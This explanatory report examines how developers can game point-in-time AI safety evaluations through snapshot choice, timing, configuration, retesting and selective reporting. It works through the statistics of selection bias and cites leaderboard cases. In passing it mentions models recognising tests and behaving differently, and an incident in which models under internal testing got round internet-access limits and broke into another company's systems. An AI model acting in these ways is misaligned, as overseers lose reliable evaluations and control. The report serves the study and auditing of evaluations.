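# Gaming of point-in-time AI safety evaluations, and how evaluation timing can be audited

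## What a point-in-time safety evaluation fixes and what it leaves to the developer

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, or how it tends to behave, used to help decide whether the system is safe to use. Developers of the most capable models run these tests, as do government institutes and independent organisations. Common subjects are help with biological weapons, breaking into computer networks, and deception. Most are point-in-time evaluations, in which a tester examines one version of a system, on one date or over a short period, and others then rely on the result for longer. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute described an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and thought the science was too young for such a test to certify that a system is safe.

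The developer usually decides which version the testers get and when they get it. A developer could game the evaluation by choosing a version or time that makes the system look safer than it is in ordinary use. A result can also overstate a system's safety without anyone intending it, and the two cases look much the same from outside.

### One model, from training to update

A developer begins training Heron, an invented model, in January. Heron consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts step by step. Engineers save copies of the weights at intervals, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Until June, Heron learns to predict text (pre-training). The developer then trains it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests (post-training). When something goes wrong, the engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and continue differently from there,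 so the model's history has branches as well as stages.

Some testing already happens in these months. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among its member developers, the Frontier Model Forum describes quick automated tests during training that give early warning of a jump in ability. It also cautions that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. Developers keep some choice over when to test. One company document, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for tests after a pre-training or post-training run, "on various candidates of a model version".

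In August the developer's own staff start using Heron to write code and run experiments. Such internal deployment often comes before public release and begins before most outside testing, so harm can occur before those tests. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points to theft of a model's weights and misuse by people inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model meant only for internal use may never undergo the outside tests that a planned launch would prompt. It cites an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, during internal testing, got round limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote in September 2026 that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught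 that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

Heron's main safety tests take place in September, on a version close to the final one. The testers evaluate a checkpoint together with its instructions, tools and safeguards as they stand on a given date. Here, "snapshot" means that exact system, whereas in the AI Security Institute's remark it means the evaluation itself. Elicitation is the testers' effort to draw out what the model can do. The AI Security Institute's methods include rewording prompts, training the model further on the kind of task in question, getting past its safeguards, and building software around it that gives it tools and repeated attempts.

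On 1 October the developer releases Heron with a system card, the document in which it reports the safety tests. It adds web search in November and trains the weights further in January, but keeps the name. The card still describes the model as it was in September. The AI Security Institute lists new tools, further training and longer inputs among the changes that may call for another test. It also includes the case where outsiders publish a new way around the safeguards, which would make the September result out of date even if the developer had changed nothing.

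### What the developer chooses

The figure in Heron's card depends on five decisions: which snapshot the testers get, when they get it, how long they have it, how it is configured, and which results the developer publishes.

Suppose that in September the developer has four candidate versions of Heron that are about equally useful and comply with 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.1% and 1.8% of dangerous requests. It sends the 0.4% candidate to outside testers, then releases the 1.1% candidate because trial users prefer its style. The card accurately describes the tested candidate, but not the model on sale. Releasing the candidate with the best score leaves a milder problem. Part of that score is probably luck, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to make a model look safer than it is, which is known as the selection effect or winner's curse.

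The date of a test can affect its results even when the model's weights stay fixed. For example, Heron's developer might tighten the filter on incoming requests on 10 September, two days before an outside test, and loosen it in October after customers complain that it blocks harmless questions. The refusal rate in the card would then apply only to the few weeks when the filter was stricter. Charnock and colleagues also warn that when developers can choose whether to commission a review, they may be more willing to do so when they expect good results.

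The length of access determines which kinds of test are possible as well as how much testing gets done. In the invented case, testers get Heron for five working days. They finish the automated question sets, find nothing alarming, and never start on the long attack scenarios, which would have taken a month to build. The AI Security Institute says its automated tests take a few days, its standard manual work one to two weeks, and its deepest assessments several weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports access periods ranging from none before release to more than 20 business days, and notes that two outside testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that some testers were getting days where they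 had once had weeks, often through a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers.

Configuration covers everything about the tested system and the test conditions beyond the model's name. Heron's testers might question the model in a chat window, one prompt at a time, while its customers let it work for hours with a command line and a web browser. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results in one format did not predict the size of the gap. The computing budget also affects results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with performance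 still rising at the largest budget. So a developer that wanted a low score for dangerous ability could get one by testing with a small budget and plain tools, without making a false statement. To get a flattering result on a test of safeguards, it could use strict filters and a weak attacker.

The developer's last choice is which result to publish. Three times over the summer, Heron's developer measures how often the model deceives its users. It finds rates of 4%, 7% and 2%, and reports only the 2% in the model card. One remedy is for outsiders to keep access to the same version so that they can repeat the measurement. In their paper on outside access, Charnock and colleagues list this among the protections against cherry-picked runs. Another remedy is preregistration, in which the tester writes down the method and the scoring before starting. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this guards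 against "fishing" for a result, but also that testers often discover the flaws in a new test only while running it, and then a rigid plan does harm. That caveat is fair, so a change of method halfway through is weak evidence about motive.

### Scheduling, selection and window-dressing

Suppose now that Heron's card looks reassuring and that months of use look worse. Three explanations are open.

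Ordinary scheduling probably explains much of why safety testing happens late and in a hurry. The final version of a model does not exist until just before release. Apollo Research writes in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that the tests need a final or near-final checkpoint, and that every day spent on them delays the release. Even a developer with no wish to mislead anyone will therefore rush the tests in the last weeks. If it fixes a fault afterward, the model card will describe a slightly different model from the one released.

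Unintended selection works through many small decisions. Apollo Research gives the example of engineers who notice an unwelcome behaviour during training and either fix the reward that encouraged it or add training data that masks it. Each response can be reasonable, but repeated often enough, this loop becomes an optimisation process and may produce a model that only looks good on the signs the engineers were watching. Similarly, a team that reruns a bad test score because it suspects a bug, but accepts a good score without checking it, will publish inflated results, even if nobody intends to.

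Window-dressing means deliberately making a system look better on the date of measurement than in the period around it. The term comes from banking, where the measurements are taken on reporting dates. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) collects cases of firms gaming tests of other products. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. Some smartphones run faster during common benchmarks. HP printers accepted other makers' ink cartridges during testing, but HP issued a software update programmed to start rejecting them several months later. The printer case is the most relevant here because it depended on timing. These cases show that companies do game tests when the results matter commercially, but they are not evidence that any AI developer has done so. Direct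 proof of deliberate timing in AI safety testing is scarce.

The published score is the same under all three explanations. What differs is the record behind it and what happens when somebody tests again.

| Explanation | What the developer's records would show | What a retest would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary scheduling | The release calendar set the test date before any results existed; models with bad scores had the same late, short window | The tested snapshot scores about the same under the same conditions; the released version may do better or worse |
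| Unintended selection | Several candidates or reruns, and choices that staff made with the scores in view, each for a plausible reason | The chosen snapshot tends to do worse on a fresh run of the same test |
| Window-dressing | A change shortly before the test and its reversal soon after; messages that connect the date or version with the hoped-for result | Performance falls once the test is over, and the pattern returns at later releases |

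The explanations can overlap, and the pattern in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Heron's developer loosened its filter in October because customers complained, but an intent to game the evaluation would have left the same trace. Establishing intent would take a message, a witness, or a run of releases that the calendar cannot explain, and nearly all of this evidence is inside the company. Apollo Research proposes that developers log each intervention during a training run, with the observation that prompted it, and share the log with outside reviewers. Such a log would expose selection fairly well, but it would expose window-dressing only if the people responsible had written down their real reasons.

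Gaming by the developer differs from a problem that has had more attention, in which the model itself behaves differently because it recognises a test. Volkswagen's software recognised the test, but engineers had designed it to do so, so that case counts as gaming by the developer. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, against under 1% of real conversations. An honest developer could test the released version of such a model on a random date and still get a flattering result, while a dishonest one could game the date with a model that doesn't recognise tests. A surprise date makes it harder for the developer to prepare, but it doesn't stop a model from recognising the test. Averaging scores across settings doesn't help by itself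 either, as Vishwarupe and colleagues prove with two models. One scores 1 in test-like settings and 0 in ordinary use, the other scores one half in both, and their averages over an equal mix of settings are identical.

### Averages, maturity and tails

Against gaming by the developer, three checks are useful, and each catches something that the others miss.

An evaluation can average a model's behavior over a period instead of measuring it on a single date. Suppose that over 100 days Heron complies with 1% of dangerous requests during the 20 days around its test and with 4% during the other 80. The point-in-time figure is 1%. The period average, which counts each day equally, is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.4%. An exposure-weighted average counts each date or version in proportion to its use, so it is closer than the period average to what users encounter. If 95% of the dangerous requests arrive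 in the 80 worse days, because that is when the public has access, the exposure-weighted average is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 4% = 3.85%.

Maturity has no settled meaning in AI evaluation. Where the word occurs, it usually describes the science of testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the auditing field "developing but still immature", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar judgement about research into metrics. As a working definition, a tested system's maturity is how far its training, elicitation and real use had progressed at the time of the test. The closest existing guidance is the Frontier Model Forum's advice to compare models at comparable stages of development. A system can be further along in one of the three than in the others. Heron in September has nearly finished weights, but only five days of elicitation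 and no public users, so it is mature only in its training. A low score for dangerous ability is weaker evidence for a system like that than for one that skilled testers have worked on for two months.

Tail exposure is the expected harm from rare failures or short bad periods, which a small test or an average can miss. If Heron fails badly once in 10,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests will find no failures about nine times in ten. At ten million requests a day, the same rate means about a thousand failures daily. If a faulty update switches off the filter for two days in a hundred, the average over the whole period changes little, though most of the serious harm may occur in those two days. Testing before release cannot anticipate every kind of failure, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but it can do better than a fixed list of questions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before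 Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that simulates ordinary use of a model before its release. In retrospective analyses, the method helped identify categories of failure that nobody had been tracking at the time. Models that use tools remained the hardest case, because a faithful simulation may have to rebuild the outside systems the tools act on.

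## The statistics of choosing among snapshots and dates

Suppose Heron's developer has ten snapshots, and each fails on 2% of prompts by complying with a dangerous request. The developer tests each snapshot on 2,000 prompts and publishes the lowest failure rate. The published rate will average about 1.52%, although every snapshot's true rate is 2%.

### How luck lowers the best score

A snapshot with a true failure rate of 2% fails about 40 times in 2,000 prompts, but the count varies from test to test. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000), or 0.31 percentage points, so measured rates of 1.7% and 2.3% would both be unremarkable. A developer who picks the lowest of ten scores gets a snapshot whose measured rate happened to fall below its true rate.

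How much this helps depends on how much of the error the snapshots share. If all ten answer the same 2,000 prompts, and the prompts happen to be easy, every score falls together and the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. Choice can exploit only the part of the error that is peculiar to each snapshot. Let p be the true rate, s the standard error, k the number of snapshots and ρ the correlation between their scores. The shared part then makes up a fraction ρ of the variance, and each snapshot's own part has a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ). So

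expected lowest score = p − s × √(1 − ρ) × c(k)

where c(k) is the average of the largest of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten draws, c is 1.54. Independent scores give 2% − 0.313 × 1.54 = 1.52%. A correlation of 0.9 shrinks the effect by a factor of √0.1, or 0.32, and the lowest score averages 1.85%.

| Snapshots tested | Average lowest score, independent | Average lowest score, correlation 0.9 |
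| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 2 | 1.82% | 1.94% |
| 5 | 1.64% | 1.88% |
| 10 | 1.52% | 1.85% |
| 50 | 1.30% | 1.78% |

These figures use a normal approximation, which treats the count of failures as following a bell curve. With 40 expected failures the error is small, and the exact binomial distribution gives about 1.53% for ten independent snapshots. The approximation becomes inaccurate when failures are rare. If the true rate were 0.1%, a snapshot would fail twice in 2,000 prompts on average, and would show no failures about 14% of the time. A developer with ten such snapshots and independent results would have about a three in four chance of finding at least one with no failures.

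### A lucky score and a safer snapshot

Checkpoints from one training run also differ in how safe they really are, so the snapshot with the lowest score is usually both safer and luckier than average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies systems that test several changes to themselves and keep the best, gives a formula for the split. If real differences account for a share h² of the variance in measured scores, then on average the same share of the winner's measured lead is real and the rest is luck.

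Suppose the ten snapshots have an average failure rate of 2%, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.31 points, the same as the measurement error. Then h² is one half. The lowest measured rate will average about 1.32%, and the true rate of that snapshot will average about 1.66%. If the developer releases that snapshot, users get a better model than a random pick would have given them, but the system card understates its failure rate by about 0.34 points. If the developer releases one of the others, users get a model that fails about 2% of the time, while the system card still lists 1.32%. Half of this second gap comes from lucky measurement error, and the other half from testing a snapshot that really was safer than the one released.

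The same formula for luck applies when a developer tests a single snapshot on ten dates with fresh prompts each time. If snapshots really differ, the developer can release the one that scored best, but there is no equivalent remedy for real differences between dates, because a filter tightened before one test may be loosened later.

Selection can also occur with only one candidate, if the developer accepts results that look good and discards the rest. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* analyses a change that makes a system worse by an amount e, measured with an error whose standard deviation is also e. Averaged over all tests, the measurement is correct. But the change looks like an improvement about one time in six, and in those cases the measurement is too favourable by 1.53e on average. The accepted results therefore show an average improvement of about 0.5e, although the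 change made the system worse by e.

Selection bias is smaller when tests are large and the candidates clearly differ. In the simulations of *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of selection in randomised experiments, the bias was largest when samples were small, outcomes were noisy and candidates were nearly tied. Late candidates for release are probably nearly tied, since the developer has already dropped the obviously bad ones.

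### How many hidden tries a claim survives

The formula needs k and ρ, but an outsider usually knows neither. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) start instead from a published lead on a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by test score. They calculate how many hidden variants the provider would have had to try for luck alone to explain the lead.

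In their model a provider privately scores k variants and submits the best one, and the board shows its lead over a fixed rival. Yang and Chen then assume that every variant is exactly as good as the rival. Of all the cases in which no variant is truly better, this one makes a large lead most likely, so a lead that is too big for this case is too big for the others. The probability that the best of k variants leads by more than m is

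P(lead > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k]

Here G is the part of the error that all k leads share, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. Once G is fixed, the remaining errors are independent, so the chance that all k leads stay below m is a kth power. One minus that power is the chance that at least one lead exceeds m. The largest k that keeps the overall probability at or below 5% is the number of hidden tries the claim survives. Since ρ is unknown, Yang and Chen plot this number against ρ and leave readers to judge which correlation is plausible. For instance, a value of 17 at a correlation of 0.56 would mean the claim survives up to 17 variants if every pair correlates at 0.56 or more. It would not estimate how many variants the provider tried.

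Their calculations give the lead, in standard errors, that a claim needs at the 5% level when scores of variant and rival correlate at 0.5:

| Hidden variants | Independent leads | Variants correlate at 0.7 | Variants correlate at 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 2.57 | 2.32 | 2.08 |
| 27 | 2.90 | 2.55 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 3.28 | 2.81 | 2.37 |

If the variants were identical, the number of tries would make no difference, because a copy cannot score higher than the original by chance.

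The correlation ρ must be calculated from the score the board ranks by. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. When they pooled all the questions, the variants' answers correlated at 0.90. But the board gives each benchmark equal weight, and a short test is noisier than a long one. GSM8K had under 9% of the questions but accounted for about 91% of the variance in the combined score, and the variants agreed much less on it, so the combined scores correlated at only 0.46. In the formula for the lowest score, the factor √(1 − ρ) is 0.32 when ρ is 0.90 and 0.73 when ρ is 0.46, so a developer who used the pooled figure would underestimate the luck by more than half. The pooled figure is not always higher, however. When Yang and Chen treated whole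 MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the units that could have been different, the correlation of the same combined scores rose to 0.92.

Yang and Chen then audited 394 claims on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, each stating that a model beats the next-ranked model from another provider. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 391 of the claims failed an ordinary significance test, before any allowance for hidden variants. For most claims, the benchmark was too small to separate the models even without hidden selection. The claim for first place had a lead of 2.61 standard errors. It remained significant with up to about 13 to 17 hidden variants at correlations that Yang and Chen took from public model families, but with only eight at a correlation of 0.56 once they allowed for errors in the other inputs. To remain significant with 27 variants, the number that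 Meta tested before one release, it would need a correlation of at least 0.849. One claim on the leaderboard's second version, with a lead of 3.01 standard errors, remained significant after every adjustment in their main audit. Yang and Chen stress that a failed claim is not evidence that the provider tested anything in secret.

The arithmetic is easier to apply to safety scores than the audit is. Safety claims often compare a model with a limit instead of a rival. The formula treats scores compared with a fixed limit like leads over a rival whose scores correlate with the variants' at 0.5, so the thresholds in the table apply unchanged. For example, if the limit is 2% and the test has 2,000 prompts, a single snapshot must score about 1.49% or less to show at the 5% level that it is below the limit. The best of ten snapshots must score about 1.35% or less if their scores correlate at 0.9,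 and about 1.20% or less if they are independent. A published score of 1.4% is therefore adequate evidence if the developer tested one snapshot, but not if it chose the best of ten.

The method also requires conditions that safety testing often doesn't meet. It assumes roughly normally distributed scores, so it doesn't suit a test with three failures or none. It needs results for each prompt, which an outside reader of a system card rarely has. Correlations measured on mathematics and general knowledge may not hold for dangerous requests, where two versions may fail on different prompts. A safety score that gives equal weight to a category with 50 prompts and one with 2,000 would have the same problem as MMLU and GSM8K. Most seriously, Yang and Chen's guarantee covers a family of variants fixed in advance and excludes new candidates made in response to the benchmark's results, which safety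 teams routinely produce when they test a model, train against its failures and test it again.

### Correcting the winner's score

A developer that has the results for all its candidates can do better than an outsider, because it can estimate how much luck raised the winner's score and subtract that amount. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) does this by resampling. The method draws 268 tasks at random from a benchmark of 500, allowing repeats, and ranks all the models on that sample. It then records how much higher the top model scores on the sample than on the full benchmark. The correction is the average of this excess over thousands of draws, scaled to the size of the full benchmark. The samples are smaller than the benchmark because ordinary full-size resampling can fail when the leading models are nearly tied.

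To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on one half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Over 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. In simulations where they knew the true scores, it reduced the winner's average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical error of any one winner's score (its root mean squared error) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the method removes the average bias but not the random error around it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair with 500 tasks, the correction lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. That difference of 0.9 points is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. The largest corrections, of 3.07 and 3.86 points, were on two benchmarks with 50 tasks each. The bias shrinks with the square root of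 the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. On safety tests with low failure rates, the bias would be smaller in points but could be larger in proportion. In the example of ten independent snapshots, the reported failure rate is almost a quarter too low.

The simpler approach is to choose the snapshot on one set of prompts and score it on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea for developers who search through many prompts or program settings and keep the best. Its method splits the test questions repeatedly, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages over the splits. In the paper's summaries for mathematics and law questions, the best candidate's score on the questions used to choose it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while the new method's estimate was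 within 0.2 points of it.

That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The reference value is the score of a rule that spreads its choice over the shortlist, and the method estimates that same score. At the setting Zhang and colleagues used, a candidate that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average of the candidates. Part of the gap of 1.0 to 3.1 points may therefore be a real advantage of the best candidate. They acknowledge that the comparison mixes estimation error with differences between the rules.

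Both methods can overcorrect. Xu and colleagues warn that theirs may do so when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise, and *Valuing Winners* found the same with aggressive corrections of near-ties. Overcorrecting a safety score makes the model look less safe than it is, which is better than making it look safer. Neither method can account for a candidate whose results the developer leaves out.

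### Retesting until a pass

Heron's developer might keep one snapshot and repeat the test. If the rule allows at most 40 failures in 2,000 prompts, a snapshot with a true failure rate of 2.2%, slightly over the 2% limit, will pass about 30% of the time. If the developer retries with fresh prompts after each failure, the chance of passing within five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The developer can then publish the passing result and accurately describe how it ran that test. Rerunning the same prompts helps the developer less because the results are correlated.

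Drug makers call this "testing into compliance", which BioPharm International, a trade magazine, describes as testing a lot repeatedly until one sample falls within the limits and then accepting the lot on that result. It became a major issue for the industry after a 1993 lawsuit between the US government and Barr Laboratories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on failed tests in 2006 partly to stop the practice, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006). The current version, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), starts from the rule that companies must investigate a failed test and keep a written record of the investigation, even if they reject the batch. Investigators must find out whether the measurement or the manufacturing was at fault, and they may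 blame the laboratory only if they have clearly established an error there. By that standard, an AI developer would have to find a bug in the test before discarding a bad safety score because of that bug.

Fixing a fault and retesting is different, because the fix can change the true rate. If further training brings Heron's rate from 2.2% down to 1.2%, it will pass a fresh test more than 99% of the time. The prompts have to be new, since training may have fixed little beyond the model's failures on the old ones. The developer still has to count its tries, even when it claims a fix. If the training doesn't change the true rate, each retest has another 30% chance of passing, and five tries again give an 83% chance of at least one pass. A larger final test reduces the problem. With 20,000 prompts and the same 2% limit, a snapshot at 2.2% passes about 3% of the time, and five tries give about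 a 13% chance of at least one pass.

The developer can also retest without noticing, by watching results come in and stopping when they look good. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) simulates this by picking the best-looking of eight candidates, gathering fresh results for it, and checking repeatedly whether it has reached a required success rate. For a candidate with a true rate of 89.9%, just short of the requirement, a test designed for a single look wrongly passed 190 of 1,000 runs. Two procedures that allow for repeated looks passed none, but they needed more results to recognise a good candidate. A candidate with a true rate of 98% typically needed 54 results to pass the single-look test, compared with 240 and 1,461 for the other two procedures.

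Anytime-valid tests are statistical tests that stay valid no matter when the tester stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies them to AI audits. Such a test can be understood as a series of bets against the claim that the system is below standard. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets on each result in turn, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the tester cannot expect to come out ahead, no matter when they stop, and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. So if the tester accepts a system only on reaching 20 units, a substandard system has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checks one such test on 8,000 simulated records of a system exactly at the borderline. In the worst of six settings, the test wrongly certified 4.71% of them.

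That certificate remains valid regardless of later results. This is correct if the system's failure rate stays the same, but a developer that changes Heron's filter after certification needs a new test.

### What a clean record rules out

Even a single honest test with no failures cannot rule out a fairly high failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the tester can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.3%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

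Choosing the best of several snapshots weakens the bound further. With a true rate of 0.3%, each snapshot has a 5% chance of a clean record, but the chance of at least one clean record among ten snapshots is 40% if the results are independent. A reader who knows that the developer picked the best of ten can rule out only rates above about 0.53%.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines how much a clean record should change a reader's mind, using the example of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If a reader initially thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean record on all 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, lowering its probability from 50% to about 44%. The same record is strong evidence when the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%. For rare harms, Kaur recommends better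 attacks over more prompts. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from ordinary prompts used to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from 0.05%.

These calculations assume independent trials. A thousand prompts that reword 50 questions may provide little more evidence than the 50 alone, in which case the bound is nearer 6% than 0.3%. Asking each prompt only once is also a weak test, because a model's answers to the same prompt can vary. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tested a small model on the same prompts many times. The model still failed about 5.5% of the time at the most conservative setting for randomness, and the study concludes that one to three samples per prompt cannot show that a model is free of failures.

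Some published results lack the details needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined evaluation reports from several developers and points out that "0%" without a number of trials or a rounding rule does not necessarily mean zero failures. A developer that rounds to whole percentages could report a rate of 0.4% as 0%. The study chose reports that contained zero or near-zero results, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

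### Averages, peaks and how to game them

A clean record in September also doesn't guarantee safe behavior in November. Suppose testers measure Heron every week for thirteen weeks. It fails on 1% of dangerous requests in twelve of the weeks and on 5% in the remaining week, when a faulty update weakens its filter. Word of the weakness spreads, so 40% of the period's dangerous requests arrive that week.

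| Summary | Result | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test in one ordinary week | 1% | The bad week |
| Period average | (12 × 1% + 5%) / 13 = 1.31% | Whether the rate was steady, and how much use each week had |
| Peak week | 5% | How long it lasted and how many requests it affected |
| Exposure-weighted average | 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6% | When the failures happened |

A tester who picks one week at random will miss the bad one twelve times in thirteen. The period average includes the bad week, but a steady rate of 1.31% would give the same average. The exposure-weighted average is the right summary for the number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the failure rate times the number of requests. With a million dangerous requests over the thirteen weeks, Heron fails 26,000 times,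 20,000 of them in the bad week. Using the period average as the failure rate would give about 13,000.

Selecting the peak also biases the result, but upward. If Heron's true rate were 1% every week, and testers used 2,000 prompts each time, the highest of thirteen independent results would average about 1.37%. A developer could fairly object to a rule that treated this as a bad week. The peak also depends on the unit of time. A week averaging 5% could consist of two days at 15% and five at 1%.

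Averaging removes the advantage of choosing a single date, but the developer can still choose the period and the weights. A developer that starts counting the week after the faulty update can publish an average of 1%. One that extends the period to a year with no other bad weeks gets 1.08%. In the example, weighting weeks equally instead of by use halves the figure. The developer could also weight by all requests instead of dangerous ones, which would hide the bad week if ordinary traffic stayed level while attacks rose.

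The choice of test items can have a larger effect than either. Suppose that Heron fails on 5% of 2,000 hard prompts. If the developer adds 8,000 easy prompts on which Heron never fails, the average failure rate drops to 1%, though the model hasn't changed. The developer can also lower the average by changing how it weights groups of prompts. Suppose a test has ten categories, and Heron fails on 10% of prompts in one category and 0.2% in each of the others. Weighting the categories equally gives an average of 1.18%. If the weak category has only 50 of the test's 5,000 prompts, the average over all prompts is about 0.3%.

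A developer could also lower its reported failure rate, without running another test, by choosing the definition of a failure after seeing the results. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compared models on 90 prompts, with 9,000 answers from each model, under three definitions. The narrowest counted only harmful answers, the next added answers that failed to refuse, and the broadest added gibberish. A GPT-OSS model produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while a Gemma model produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time.

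## Selection observed on public leaderboards

The best-documented case of providers testing several versions of a model and publishing the score of one comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Its scores measure which answers people like, so they are weak evidence about safety. But they matter commercially, because consumers, investors and technology companies all treat the ranking as a credible sign of quality, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026).

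### How votes become a ranking

A user types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a score and picks the scores that best explain all the votes together. On the chess-style scale that the Arena uses,

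P(model i beats model j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ) / 400))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes. The leading models are much closer than that. Hays and colleagues report that the first-ranked model beat the twentieth in 58% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or about three points per place.

Providers can also enter unreleased models. Each model appears under a codename, users vote on it as usual, and the provider gets the result privately. Only models that become public receive a public score. A provider can therefore enter several variants and release the one voters prefer. Arena's *FAQ* openly describes this as the purpose of the codenamed models, saying that companies try many variations anyway and the Arena lets the public influence which ones go forward.

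### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that this practice distorted the ranking. The researchers combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The Arena's public data leaves out private tests. To find these tests, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles (votes between two models) from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them.

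They attributed ten private variants to Google and 27 to Meta, all of Meta's in March, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. The 27 is an estimate because, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, models sometimes misidentify their maker. The paper discloses that eight of the thirteen researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals.

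Meta's gain from choosing among variants can't be determined from their number alone, so Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulating a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and recording the highest score as the family grew. The paper reports two inconsistent results, a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points for twenty in its main text. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27. The 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier version of the simulation. In either case, the estimated gain depends largely on the assumed spread between variants.

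In a live experiment in March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, in the Arena without disclosing that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models ranked between them. They also entered two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

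The Arena's error ranges for the identical copies were about 21 points either way. If these are 95% ranges and the errors are independent, identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. So the experiment shows that ordinary noise could move a model four places, but it doesn't reveal a fault in the scoring. Choosing the higher-scoring of two such copies would gain about six points on average. Noise alone would produce a gap of 38 points only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one of the larger variants.

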